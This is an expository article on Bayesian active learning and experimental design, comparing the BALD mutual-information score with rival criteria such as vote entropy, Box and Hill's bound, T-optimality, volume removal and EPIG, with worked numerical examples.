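Machine-learning researchers also use the BALD formula to report how far a prediction can be trusted. They call the entropy of the averaged prediction the *total* uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models' predictions is the *aleatoric* part, which comes from chance, and the mutual information is the *epistemic* part, which comes from lack of knowledge. Wimmer and colleagues challenged the use of mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and it has been disputed since.

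Wimmer and colleagues list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and show that mutual information lacks several of them. Suppose one person thinks the probability θ of a "yes" response is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which many people treat as complete ignorance. The mutual information between θ and the response is then only 0.28 bits. For a second person, who knows that θ is either 0 or 1 and thinks both equally likely, it is 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues object that the second person knows more, having ruled out everything in between, and should not get the higher score. They conclude that mutual information is "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance".

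They also require the score to stay the same when the range of plausible values shifts without changing width. Mutual information fails this requirement too, though by less than they report. They give 0.04 bits for a uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.7 and 0.08 bits for one between 0.45 and 0.85. The second value should be about 0.043 bits, which agrees with the figure in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026).

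The ordering that Wimmer and colleagues find odd is the right one for choosing queries. A single response determines θ if θ is either 0 or 1, but reveals little if θ could be anything from 0 to 1, just as one toss reveals little about a coin's bias. They accept that the numbers make sense in this way, and note that active learning uses mutual information for a slightly different purpose, reducing uncertainty about the parameters. An investigator who wants to know how much a response will reveal can accept most of their criticism and still use the score.

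In three of their four image recognition experiments, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as the training set grew, even though the true noise in a dataset doesn't depend on how much of it a model has seen. The second term of the BALD score is the same estimate, so early in learning it may be a poor guide to which queries are noisy.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object to the averaged prediction instead. They argue that measuring each model's distance from the average treats the average as if it were the true model, although it may not resemble any candidate's prediction. They propose averaging the KL divergence over all pairs of models. This did better than mutual information in seven of eight comparisons, which covered two tasks of spotting unusual images and four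 ways of sampling models. They left active learning to future work.

The objection is weaker when the aim is to choose a query. In the derivation of the score, the averaged prediction is the investigator's own forecast of the response, and the derivation does not require that forecast to be true. The pairwise measure also can no longer be interpreted as an amount of information, since it is 1.27 bits for query B and a yes/no answer can provide at most 1 bit.

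Alamri and colleagues argue that researchers can settle part of the dispute by first choosing how to score predictions and then deriving the measure of uncertainty from that score, as in the earlier derivation of mutual information from a logarithmic score. Under squared error, the disagreement between models is the variance of their predictions, which, unlike mutual information, stays the same when a range of plausible values shifts. In their view, the properties that Wimmer and colleagues ask for are constraints on the scoring rule. But squared error still doesn't make the uniform belief the most uncertain one, because the variance is larger when θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 (0.25) than when θ is uniform (0.083). Schweighofer (2024) similarly concludes, in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, that the best measure in practice depends on the predicting model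 and the data.

A separate argument is about whether more data would remove the uncertainty that mutual information measures. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) supports the view that it would. Under standard regularity conditions, the mutual information between the parameters and a new response shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. One would expect uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge to shrink as data is added.

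Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case where the mutual information doesn't shrink at all. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and labels can be collected at two places. At the first, labels are fair coin tosses independent of the bit, and at the second, every label equals the bit. If all the training data come from the first place, the mutual information between the bit and a label at the second stays at 1 bit however much data is collected, although a single label from the second place would reduce it to zero. Young concludes that epistemic uncertainty can't be both the mutual information and the part of uncertainty that disappears with more training data.

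Young's example shows the advantage of BALD when the investigator can choose queries. The BALD score is 0 at the first place and 1 bit at the second, so the investigator queries the second, where the label is informative. Maximum-entropy sampling scores both places equally, because each label seems as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, help to explain why the BALD score works well for choosing data, although it is disputed as a measure of uncertainty. In their simulations with very simple models, the score was often a poor estimate of how much a prediction's uncertainty would eventually fall with unlimited data, but a better estimate of how much the next response would reveal about the parameters. The second quantity is the relevant one for an investigator who chooses one query at a time. In their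 active learning experiments, BALD led to more accurate models than choosing by predictive entropy, even though predictive entropy tended to be the better estimate of the eventual fall. They don't claim that these results hold everywhere.

In practice, people who use neural networks often train an ensemble and treat its members as samples from the posterior. Young proves that the members' disagreement can reflect the training procedure rather than posterior uncertainty. In one idealised case, training drives all the members to the same predictions, so their disagreement falls to zero while the true mutual information stays positive. In another, the disagreement comes from the random starting weights, and a training setting determines its size. If that setting only scales all the scores by the same factor, the ranking of queries may stay the same. But if the members all agree, every query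 scores zero and the investigator can't use the scores to rank them.

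## Other ways to measure disagreement between models

The BALD score compares whole probability distributions, weights each candidate by its posterior probability and takes logarithms. Other measures of disagreement leave out one or more of these steps, usually because the result is easier to compute. They can rank queries differently from the BALD score, which puts B first, C second and D far behind.

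### Counting votes

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed *query by committee* in 1992 for candidates that give every input a definite label. As each input arrives, the learner draws two candidates at random from those that fit all the labels so far, and requests the label only if the two disagree. Freund and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, this takes exponentially fewer labels than random choice to reach a given accuracy. If a share s of the remaining candidates predicts "yes", two random draws disagree with probability 2s(1 − s), which is highest for an even split. The learner therefore tends to request labels that eliminate about half of the candidates. *Generalized binary search* instead looks for the input that splits the candidates most evenly.

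A larger committee gives a finer measure. If V(y) of the k members choose response y, the *vote entropy* is

Σ (V(y)/k) × log₂(k/V(y)), summed over the responses y.

For deterministic candidates, this equals mutual information, apart from random variation in which candidates are drawn for the committee, because the vote shares estimate the averaged prediction and there is no response noise to subtract.

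*Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 2011) extended the method to candidates that give probabilities. Each committee member votes for the response to which it assigns the highest probability, so its confidence no longer counts. On query B, M1 votes "yes" and the other two vote "no". Weighted by the prior, the votes split evenly, which gives a vote entropy of 1 bit. The votes on D are the same, so D also gets 1 bit, although its answer gives only 0.007 bits of information about the model. C gets 0.811 bits, so it ranks below D.

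The same thing happens in an example that Argamon-Engelson and Dagan use to recommend vote entropy. Four committee members give a blue coin probabilities of heads of 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55, and a green coin 0.48, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The vote entropy is 1 bit for blue and 0.81 for green. The mutual information is 0.007 bits for blue and 0.12 for green, so a toss of the green coin gives about 17 times as much information about which member is right. But their aim is to predict the more likely side of each coin, and the committee is evenly divided only on blue. Even for that aim, blue is an inefficient choice, because it would take about 230 tosses to reach odds of 100 to 1 between 0.45 and 0.55, and someone who picked the wrong side would still be right 45% of the time.

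Vote entropy did well on a practical task, labelling the words of English sentences by part of speech. Every variant tested significantly reduced the annotation needed, and a committee of two models, with no settings to tune, gave excellent results.

In 1998, McCallum and Nigam suggested replacing the votes with the average KL divergence of the members' predictions from their mean. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan thought it unclear whether this had any advantage over vote entropy. Queries B and D show that it does, because this measure is the BALD score with equally weighted members. *Active Learning in Physics* (2023) describes both measures and warns that both depend on a suitable committee. If the members' predictions are close to random, the choice of queries is too, and a committee of wrong models can do worse than random choice.

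### The gap between predictions

Statisticians and chemical engineers developed their own measures for experiments whose response is a number, such as a reaction rate. Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*, review them. Possibly the earliest is Hunter and Reiner's from 1965. The investigator fits two rival models to the data so far and runs the next experiment where their predictions f₁(x) and f₂(x) are furthest apart, so the score is

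[f₁(x) − f₂(x)]².

For more than two models, later authors add up the squared gaps between predicted responses over all pairs of models. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, a candidate's predicted response is its probability of "yes". B and C each score 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28, and D scores 0.02. B and C tie because the sum doesn't depend on the prior.

The squared gap between two models' predictions ranks queries as mutual information does if the models' parameters are known and the noise is normally distributed with the same size everywhere. If the noise varies, the squared gap can rank queries wrongly. Suppose the models predict 10 and 14 for one experiment, where the noise has a standard deviation of 4. For another, they predict 10 and 12, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The squared gaps are 16 and 4, which ranks the first experiment higher. But the second is more informative,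 because its predictions are two standard deviations apart and the first's are one.

Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, criticised Hunter and Reiner's score for ignoring both the experimental noise and the uncertainty in the fitted parameters. They started instead from the expected fall in entropy over the models. Hoffmann's *Numerical Aspects of Uncertainty in the Design of Optimal Experiments* shows that this is the mutual information. But even if every model predicts a normal distribution, the averaged prediction is a mixture of normal distributions, and there seems to be no exact formula for its entropy.

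Box and Hill therefore maximised an upper bound. A model's KL divergence from the averaged prediction is never more than its average divergence from the individual models. Applying this to the divergence form of the BALD score gives

I(x) ≤ Σ p(m) × p(m′) × [D(m‖m′) + D(m′‖m)], summed over all pairs of models,

where D(m‖m′) is the KL divergence between the two models' predicted responses. Schweighofer and colleagues' pairwise measure of uncertainty, from 2023, is the same quantity. If the models predict normal distributions with means f and f′ and variances s² and s′², the bracket equals

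½ × [(f − f′)² × (1/s² + 1/s′²) + s²/s′² + s′²/s² − 2],

in natural units (1 natural unit is 1.44 bits). The variances include both noise and parameter uncertainty, so the gap now counts relative to how precise the predictions are. For the two experiments above, the bracket is 1 and 4, which is the right order.

Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, found it strange to maximise an upper bound on the expected change in entropy instead of a lower one. They also warned that a model the data have almost ruled out could dominate the bound. Suppose two models have posterior probabilities of 0.49 each and a third has 0.02. One experiment separates the two leaders by two standard deviations, with the third model halfway between them. Another separates the third model from both leaders by ten standard deviations but doesn't separate the leaders. The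 bound is 1.4 bits for the first experiment and 2.8 bits for the second. The mutual information is about 0.48 bits for the first and at most 0.14 bits for the second, since that is the total uncertainty about whether the third model is true.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In most of their simulations, Meeter and colleagues found that Box and Hill's rule did well against Chernoff's procedure, which treats the leading hypothesis as true and chooses experiments to separate it from its closest rivals. To find the odd coin among three, Box and Hill's rule took 140 tosses on average and Chernoff's procedure took 201, although the theory for very large samples predicted that Chernoff's would be faster. A modified version of Chernoff's procedure took 115. But in Hoffmann's extensive simulations with regression models, the bound was surprisingly inefficient, particularly with three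 or more models, while two new approximations designed not to overstate the expected information were among the most efficient criteria.

Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti objected in 1983 to the model probabilities in Box and Hill's formula. As Olofsson and colleagues report, they pointed out that the same observations in a different order lead to different probabilities. Exact Bayesian updating doesn't have this problem, because the likelihoods multiply to the same product in any order. The problem comes from approximating each model's prediction afresh after every fit. Their own criterion leaves the model probabilities out. In a later version, the score for two models with a single numerical response is

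[(f₁ − f₂)² + 2σ²] / (s₁² + s₂²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and s₁² and s₂² add each model's parameter uncertainty to it. If the parameters are known and the predictions coincide, the score is exactly 1. A best score that isn't clearly above 1 therefore means that no available experiment can separate the models, and the investigator can stop.

Hoffmann notes that the derivation treats the errors in the two models' fitted parameters as independent, although both models are fitted to the same data. Hoffmann also notes that the inventors regard the criterion as a heuristic. When the candidates' parameters are known, only the squared gap relative to the noise matters. This ratio is 3.56 for each pair of models that B or C separates and 0.02 for each pair that D separates, so B and C tie again.

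Adding up squared gaps also favours experiments that sort the models into groups. Suppose four equally probable models predict 0, 0, 10 and 10 for one experiment and 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10 for another, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The squared gaps add up to 400 for the first and about 222 for the second. But the first experiment can only show which pair contains the true model, which gives 1 bit of information, while the second will almost always identify the true model and gives nearly 2 bits.

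Michalik and colleagues made this objection in 2010 to both Box and Hill's criterion and Buzzi-Ferraris's. Buzzi-Ferraris replied that clearly separating groups of models can be more useful than partly separating all of them. That is a fair point when the noise is large, but mutual information already makes this trade-off. Olofsson and colleagues propose a criterion that behaves similarly. They keep the BALD formula but replace the usual entropy with the *quadratic Rényi entropy*, which has an exact formula for mixtures of normal distributions. In their example with four models, it selects an experiment that separates all four when predictions are precise, and moves towards one that separates two groups as uncertainty grows.

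### Rivals that can adapt

A gap between two fitted models may close once the investigator refits them to the new data. *T-optimality*, which Atkinson and Fedorov introduced in 1975, allows for this by scoring a whole plan of queries. The plan puts a share wᵢ of the queries at each input xᵢ. One model, f₁, counts as true, with known parameters, and the rival f₂ may adjust its parameters θ to come as close to it as possible:

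T = the minimum over θ of Σ wᵢ × [f₁(xᵢ) − f₂(xᵢ, θ)]², summed over the inputs in the plan.

The T-optimal plan makes this minimum as large as possible.

Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal Discrimination Designs*, prove that T-optimal plans generally use only inputs where the rival's best approximation to the true curve has its largest error. In one example, the true curve is 1 + x + x³, for x between −1 and 1, and the rival is a straight line. A plan with only one or two inputs scores zero, because some line passes through any two points of the curve. The line that stays closest to the curve over the whole range is 1 + 1.75x. Its largest error is 0.25, at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, so every T-optimal plan uses only these inputs. One such plan puts a third of the queries at each of −0.5 and 0.5 and a sixth at each of −1 and 1.

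Box and Hill were trying to replace Hunter and Reiner's rule. According to Olofsson and colleagues, Atkinson and Fedorov instead argued that it is the only criterion that can produce T-optimal plans. Hoffmann cites proofs that, for linear models, the queries chosen by the rule form a T-optimal plan in the long run if they settle into a plan that determines both models' best parameters.

The main difficulty is that the best plan depends on the true model's parameters, which the investigator doesn't know. Dette and Titoff also warn that T-optimal plans often contain too few inputs to estimate all the parameters of the larger model. For the cubic curve, some use only three inputs, although a cubic has four coefficients. *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (Yousefi, Pronzato and colleagues, 2022) points out that the criterion applies only to independent, normally distributed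 responses with constant variance. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (Mogalle, Seufert and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version by López-Fidalgo and colleagues that allows other kinds of noise by replacing the squared gap with KL divergence.

With several rivals, T-optimality counts only the one that comes closest to the model assumed to be true. If that model is M1, a single query to B scores 0.64 and one to D scores 0.01, but one to C scores zero because it can't separate M1 from M2. Mutual information averages over the candidates instead of taking the worst case, so C scores well because it can test M3. The worst case matters to an investigator who must rule out every rival before stopping, but a plan that mixes queries can do that even if some of them score zero on their own.

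### A quadratic approximation

When candidates disagree only slightly, mutual information is itself close to a sum of squared gaps. To see this, let r be the ratio of a candidate's prediction to the averaged prediction, p(y | x, m) / p(y | x). The divergence form of the BALD score becomes

I(x) = Σ p(y | x) × [Σ p(m) × r × log₂ r],

where the outer sum runs over responses and the inner sum over candidates. Near r = 1, r × ln r is approximately (r − 1) + (r − 1)²/2. The weighted average of r over the candidates is exactly 1, so the first term averages to zero and the second to half the variance of r. A variance can also be written in terms of pairs, as the sum of the squared differences, each multiplied by the weights of both members of the pair. Substituting this and converting to bits gives

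I(x) ≈ 1/(2 ln 2) × Σ [1/p(y | x)] × [Σ p(m) × p(m′) × (p(y | x, m) − p(y | x, m′))²],

where the outer sum runs over responses and the inner sum over pairs of candidates. This needs no logarithms of the predictions.

For B, the pairs M1–M2 and M1–M3 each contribute 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.08 to the inner sum, and the third pair contributes nothing. Dividing 0.16 by the averaged prediction of 0.5 gives 0.32 for each response, or 0.64 in total, and dividing that by 2 ln 2 gives 0.46 bits. The table compares the approximation with the exact value and with Box and Hill's bound, all in bits:

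| Query | Mutual information | Quadratic approximation | Pairwise upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.531 | 0.462 | 1.268 |
| C | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.951 |
| D | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.014 |

All three columns rank the queries in the same order. For small disagreements, as with D, the bound is about twice the mutual information, so it hardly matters which the investigator maximises. For numerical responses with small gaps and the same normal noise under every model, the quadratic approximation reduces to Hunter and Reiner's squared gaps, weighted by the model probabilities and divided by the noise variance. Select-LLM, a method for finding the best of several language models, builds on this approximation.

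The close match for C is partly luck, because the approximation is about 0.05 bits too low for the "yes" response and 0.05 bits too high for "no", and the errors cancel. The approximation becomes unreliable when some candidates give a response a much higher probability than the average does. With 16 equally probable candidates that each predict a different response with certainty, the mutual information is 4 bits but the approximation gives 10.8.

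The approximation also fails for deterministic candidates on yes/no queries. If a share s of the probability is on candidates that predict "yes", the variance of the predictions is s(1 − s). Dividing it by s for "yes" and by 1 − s for "no" gives a total of 1 for any split. The approximation is therefore 0.72 bits for every query on which the candidates are not unanimous, whether the split is even (mutual information of 1 bit) or 999 to 1 (0.011 bits). Without the division by the averaged prediction, the total is 2s(1 − s), the probability that a committee of two disagrees, which is largest for an even split, as the mutual information is.

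### Volume removal and questions for people

A robot can learn what a person wants by showing them two ways of doing a task and asking which they prefer. The candidate models are *reward functions*, which score each behaviour. As in Houlsby and colleagues' preference learning, the person's choice is noisy, and nearly random if the two scores are close.

Sadigh and colleagues applied a measure called *volume removal* to this problem in 2017. After an answer y, each candidate's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to y. Before any rescaling, the total weight left is the averaged prediction p(y | x), so the answer has removed 1 − p(y | x). The robot asks the question for which even the least effective answer removes as much as possible, which makes the score

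1 − the largest p(y | x) over the possible answers.

If people always chose the option with the higher reward, each answer would eliminate the candidates it contradicted. Volume removal would then favour questions that split the candidates evenly, and it would rank two-option questions exactly as mutual information does.

Real choices are noisy, and the score depends only on the averaged prediction, so it has the same flaw as maximum-entropy sampling. Queries A, B and D all score 0.5, the maximum for two answers, and C scores 0.3. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out that a question whose options are all identical is an optimal solution, because every answer is equally likely, yet the robot learns nothing from it. The paper concludes that volume removal works in practice only because the optimisation is hard, so the search usually stops at another question before finding the useless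 one.

Even when the options differ, they may be almost equally good, which makes the question hard to answer. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether a passenger cares more about speed or comfort. It could ask the passenger to choose between a fast, rough ride and a slow, smooth one, and the passenger would choose the preferred kind with probability 0.95. It could also offer two nearly identical rides. If both kinds of passenger are equally likely, both questions score 0.5 on volume removal, but the first has 0.71 bits of mutual information and the second has almost none. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) makes the same argument for switching to mutual information.

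*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared mutual information with volume removal using simulated users on four tasks, including a driving task and one with a robot arm, and real participants on three of them. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each measure. Mutual information led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, and to significantly faster learning in every case. The experimenters also let people say that two options were about equal. This helped volume removal a great deal, as expected if many of its questions offered near-ties, but learning was still faster with mutual information.

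The real participants matter here because mutual information relies on an assumed model of when people find a choice difficult, and simulated users can be made to follow that model exactly. The same risk arises when annotators compare two replies from a language model to train a reward model, because a score based only on how unpredictable their choice is can select pairs that hardly differ.

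## What the query should be informative about

The scores so far measure how much a response reveals about which candidate model is true, but an investigator may want to know something else, and the best experiment can depend on what that is. In the enzyme experiment, one person may want to know whether the drug competes with the molecule that the enzyme acts on, which is a question about the model. Someone who already accepts that it competes may want to know how tightly the drug binds, which is a parameter. A doctor may want to predict how fast the enzyme will work at the doses patients take, and a company may have to decide whether to keep developing the drug.

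The first three aims use the same formula for mutual information and differ only in the unknown. *Gradient-based Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models using Mutual Information Lower Bounds* (Kleinegesse and Gutmann, 2021) uses the information that a response gives about a "variable of interest", which can be the model's identity, its parameters, both, or a future response. A decision also requires a loss function, which measures how bad each possible mistake is.

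### Model identity and parameters

Suppose each model m has unknown parameters θ, with probabilities p(θ | m) if that model is true. The chain rule, which earlier split the information from two successive queries, also splits the information that one response gives about two unknowns:

I(m, θ; y) = I(m; y) + I(θ; y | m).

The left side is the information about everything unknown. The first term on the right is the information about which model is true. The second is the information that someone who already knew the true model would expect to gain about its parameters.

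An investigator who only wants to identify the model can treat θ as a *nuisance parameter*, an unknown that affects the responses but that the investigator does not need to learn. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, the paper that introduced BALD, gives a version of the score for this case. It first averages each model's predictions over that model's parameters,

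p(y | x, m) = Σ p(θ | m) × p(y | x, m, θ), summed over θ,

and then puts these averages into the BALD formula, which subtracts the average of their entropies. Subtracting the average entropy of the predictions p(y | x, m, θ) instead, with both the model and its parameters fixed, gives the total information. So the order of averaging and taking entropies determines what the score measures.

In the next table, two models are equally likely, and each has one parameter that is equally likely to be low or high. The first four columns of numbers give the probability of a "yes", and the last three give information in bits.

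| Query | M1, low | M1, high | M2, low | M2, high | About the model | About the parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| F | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.266 |

E has the highest total, but it is useless for identifying the model because both models give "yes" a probability of 0.5 when their predictions are averaged over the parameter. F identifies the model but gives no information about the parameter.

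The investigator decides which unknowns are a nuisance. In a Gaussian-process model, they often care about the function and treat the kernel settings as a nuisance. Houlsby and colleagues point out that it can be the other way round, for example when the settings show which inputs are relevant.

Even when a nuisance parameter is averaged over, it can make early responses favor the wrong model. As Sloman and colleagues observe, a model's averaged prediction shifts as responses change the probabilities of its parameter values. Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 or 0.5, depending on its parameter, and the other gives 0.6 or 0. If both values are equally likely in each model, the averaged predictions are 0.7 and 0.3. Now suppose the second model is true, with the parameter value that gives 0.6. The first response is then more likely to be "yes" than "no", and a "yes" multiplies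 the odds on the first model, which is wrong, by 7/3. Further responses correct the error as they reveal the parameter.

*Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2023) calls this kind of harm *negative interference*. It concludes that the learner needs a second objective, which is to identify the distribution of the nuisance parameters, even though they are of no interest in themselves. Its analysis assumes a clear division between target and nuisance parameters. In a laboratory, the investigator may be able to avoid the problem by controlling the conditions that the nuisance parameters describe.

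For investigators who want to know both the model and its parameters, Borth proposed in 1975 to maximise the total entropy reduction, the left side of the chain rule. *Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments* (2019) uses this criterion for experiments on how much predators eat, and notes that it is the sum of the scores for the two separate aims. Such a criterion is useful because, according to *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019), the best designs for discriminating between models usually differ from the best designs for estimating parameters, and may not allow the investigator to estimate the parameters at all.

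The sum gives a bit of information about a parameter the same weight as a bit about the model. With two candidate models, there is at most 1 bit to learn about which is true, but there can be many bits to learn about a continuous parameter. Borth's criterion can therefore use many queries to learn about parameters, and it ranks E first in the table. It suits people who want to learn both the model and its parameters, but it is a poor substitute for I(m; y) if only the model matters.

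### Inputs that never come up

Someone who will use the model to make predictions needs information about the responses to future inputs, but the BALD score does not depend on what those inputs will be. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the score fails badly. The candidates are smooth functions with a Gaussian-process prior, and the function's values at inputs more than a few units apart are almost independent. The investigator wants to predict the function between 0 and 1 but measures it at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. The function and the noise both have a variance of 1, so each measurement provides half a bit of information about the function. All ten provide 5 bits, almost none of which concerns the interval from 0 to 1. With M measurements at M, 2M and so on up to M², the information about the function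 grows without limit as M increases, while the information about the predictions approaches zero.

A flexible model is most uncertain far from its data, so the BALD score tends to pick inputs at the extremes. This is acceptable when the aim is to identify the true model. The enzyme experiment needs a large amount of added molecule to separate the two models, even though that amount may never occur in a patient.

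For prediction, Bickford Smith and colleagues propose the *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG. Let q(x′) be the probability that a future input is x′, and let y′ be the response to it. Then

EPIG(x) = Σ q(x′) × I(y; y′ | x, x′), summed over the future inputs x′,

where the mutual information between the two responses is

I(y; y′ | x, x′) = Σ p(y, y′ | x, x′) × log₂(p(y, y′ | x, x′) / [p(y | x) × p(y′ | x′)]), summed over all pairs of responses.

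The joint probability comes from the candidates, which predict the two responses independently once the model is fixed:

p(y, y′ | x, x′) = Σ p(m) × p(y | x, m) × p(y′ | x′, m), summed over the candidates m.

In the running example, suppose the candidates' predictions for every future input are the same as for query C. EPIG is then 0.229 bits for C and 0.091 bits for B, although B has the higher BALD score. C scores higher because it tests M3, the only model that makes a different prediction for those inputs. If the future inputs were all like query A, on which the candidates agree, every query would score zero, because finding the true model would not improve any prediction. EPIG never exceeds the BALD score, since the response to the query and the response to the future input are connected only through the model.

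The score also measures the expected improvement in predictions. Log loss is the earlier logarithmic score with its sign reversed, applied here to forecasts of responses. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a review of how people correct image-labelling programs, shows that under exact Bayesian updating the information about future labels equals the expected fall in log loss. A learner that updates approximately can lose some of this benefit, and the expectation still depends on the learner's own beliefs.

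Bickford Smith and colleagues first tested EPIG on an artificial problem with two classes and two-dimensional inputs. They ran each method 100 times, starting each run with four labels and ending with 50. With a pool of 100,000 inputs, BALD was much less accurate than random choice, while EPIG did well. BALD's accuracy also fell as they enlarged the pool from 100 inputs to 100,000, even though all the inputs came from the same distribution as the test data. A larger pool contains more extreme points for BALD to pick.

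They then used three standard datasets of telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, with a budget of 300 labels and two kinds of model. EPIG did better than BALD in some cases and matched it in the others. Finally, they made three versions of a task with images of handwritten digits, again with 300 labels. In the first, the pool contained equal numbers of all ten digits. In the second, the digits 5 to 9 were ten times as common as 0 to 4. In the third, the task was to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool still contained all ten digits, so about 80% of it was irrelevant. EPIG beat BALD and random choice in all three, with by far the largest margin in the third. It still performed well without information about the test inputs, using random samples from the pool instead.

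Bickford Smith and colleagues argue against filtering out irrelevant inputs before using BALD, because relevance is hard to judge before training and an unusual input can still share features with the inputs that matter. EPIG takes more computation than BALD. In classification, BALD needs one pass over the sampled models for each query, while EPIG needs one for each pair of a query and a future input, so using 100 future inputs takes roughly 100 times as much work.

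### Differences too small to matter

Two neural networks with different weights may make the same predictions on almost every input, but distinguishing between them still raises a query's BALD score. An investigator can avoid this by grouping similar candidates and treating the choice within a group as a nuisance parameter. If M2 and M3 form one group, query B still provides 0.531 bits, because all its information is about whether M1 is true. Query C drops from 0.412 to 0.147 bits.

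Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing*, built a method for neural networks on this idea, called BALanCe, or Batch-BALanCe when it selects several queries at once. Instead of maximising information about groups, which can mislead an investigator who chooses one query at a time, it works with pairs of networks:

1. Draw pairs of networks from an approximate posterior.
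2. For each pair, find the share of unlabelled inputs on which the two networks predict different labels.
3. Ignore the pair if this share is no higher than a threshold τ.
4. Score each query by how strongly its possible responses would count against at least one member of each remaining pair.

For the last step, let λ(y) be the probability that one network gives to response y, divided by the highest probability it gives to any response. Let λ′(y) be the same ratio for the other network. The pair then contributes

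Σ p(y | x) × [1 − λ(y) × λ′(y)], summed over the responses y.

A response adds nothing to the score if both networks rate it as most likely, and almost its full probability if either network rates it as very unlikely. Responses that both networks rate as unlikely therefore also add to the score, so it isn't a pure measure of disagreement.

The threshold τ is proportional to the model's current error rate on a validation set. If τ is half the error rate, at 20% error two networks count as different only if they disagree on more than 10% of inputs. At 4% error, the threshold falls to 2%. The method therefore distinguishes networks with large differences first, and those with smaller differences as the error rate falls.

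*Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2022) reports that BALanCe, using 100 pairs of networks, was consistently more accurate than BALD and random choice on handwritten digits. On images of clothing, it was the only method tested that did better than random choice. On a balanced set of handwritten letters and digits, it was only slightly better than the next-best method. A variant that sorted the networks into explicit groups did worse than the pairwise method, partly because two very similar networks can end up in different groups.

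### Decisions and their losses

Information can also be accurate and relevant but useless for a decision. As noted earlier, queries B and C are equally good for someone who must name one model and only cares whether it is the right one, because either query raises the expected chance of naming it from 0.5 to 0.675. B has higher mutual information because that measure also depends on how the probability is spread over the models that the investigator doesn't name.

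The difference is larger for another decision. A company should launch a product unless M3 is true, and either mistake carries a loss of 1. With no query, the company launches, with an expected loss of 0.25. A "yes" to B lowers the probability of M3 to 0.05 and a "no" raises it to 0.45. The company launches in both cases, so B has no value for this decision. A "no" to C raises the probability of M3 to 0.75, and the company cancels the launch. Asking C therefore reduces the expected loss to 0.10, even though B gives more information about which model is true.

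In general, let L(m, a) be the loss from action a if m is true. The lowest expected loss under beliefs p is

R(p) = the minimum over a of Σ p(m) × L(m, a), summed over the candidates m,

and the value of a query is the expected fall in R:

V(x) = R(prior) − Σ p(y | x) × R(posterior after y), summed over the responses y.

With log loss on the probabilities reported for the models, V is the mutual information, as shown earlier. In *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026) argue that investigators should start from the loss they face. Finding the best action for every possible response can take too much computation, but they show that the minimum expected loss has an exact formula for weighted *Bregman divergences*, a family of losses that includes squared error and log loss. For these losses, the best action is a weighted average under the posterior,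 so the program doesn't have to search for it.

In one experiment, they compared ordinary squared error with a version that multiplies each error by the exponential of the true value. An error at a true value of 5 then counts about 150 times as much as one at 0. Starting from three labelled points, each method chose 25 more. The average losses over 25 runs were:

| How the method chose queries | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
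|---|---|---|
| Randomly | 0.92 | 343 |
| To reduce squared error | 0.34 | 107 |
| To reduce weighted squared error | 1.59 | 72 |

Each loss was lowest when the method targeted that loss. Huang and colleagues found the same on three real regression datasets. They also developed a weighted version of EPIG, which improved predictions for high-priority classes in three classification tasks.

*ACTION-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) avoids computing R by training two neural networks on simulated experiments. Each simulation draws its true parameters from the prior. One network chooses each query based on earlier responses, and the other turns the complete record into an action. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the loss from that action. The method never computes a posterior, and it works with any differentiable loss if the simulator meets some technical conditions.

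A test with handwritten digits shows the effect of choosing the wrong target. The program could look at only five small patches of each image before naming the digit. ACTION-BED named 97.4% of the test digits correctly. Deep adaptive design (DAD), which trains a network to choose informative queries, scored 81.8%. Its queries had to be informative about the whole image rather than just the digit, because DAD needs a formula for the response probabilities and none exists when only the digit is fixed. A version of DAD that doesn't need the formula scored 95.1%.

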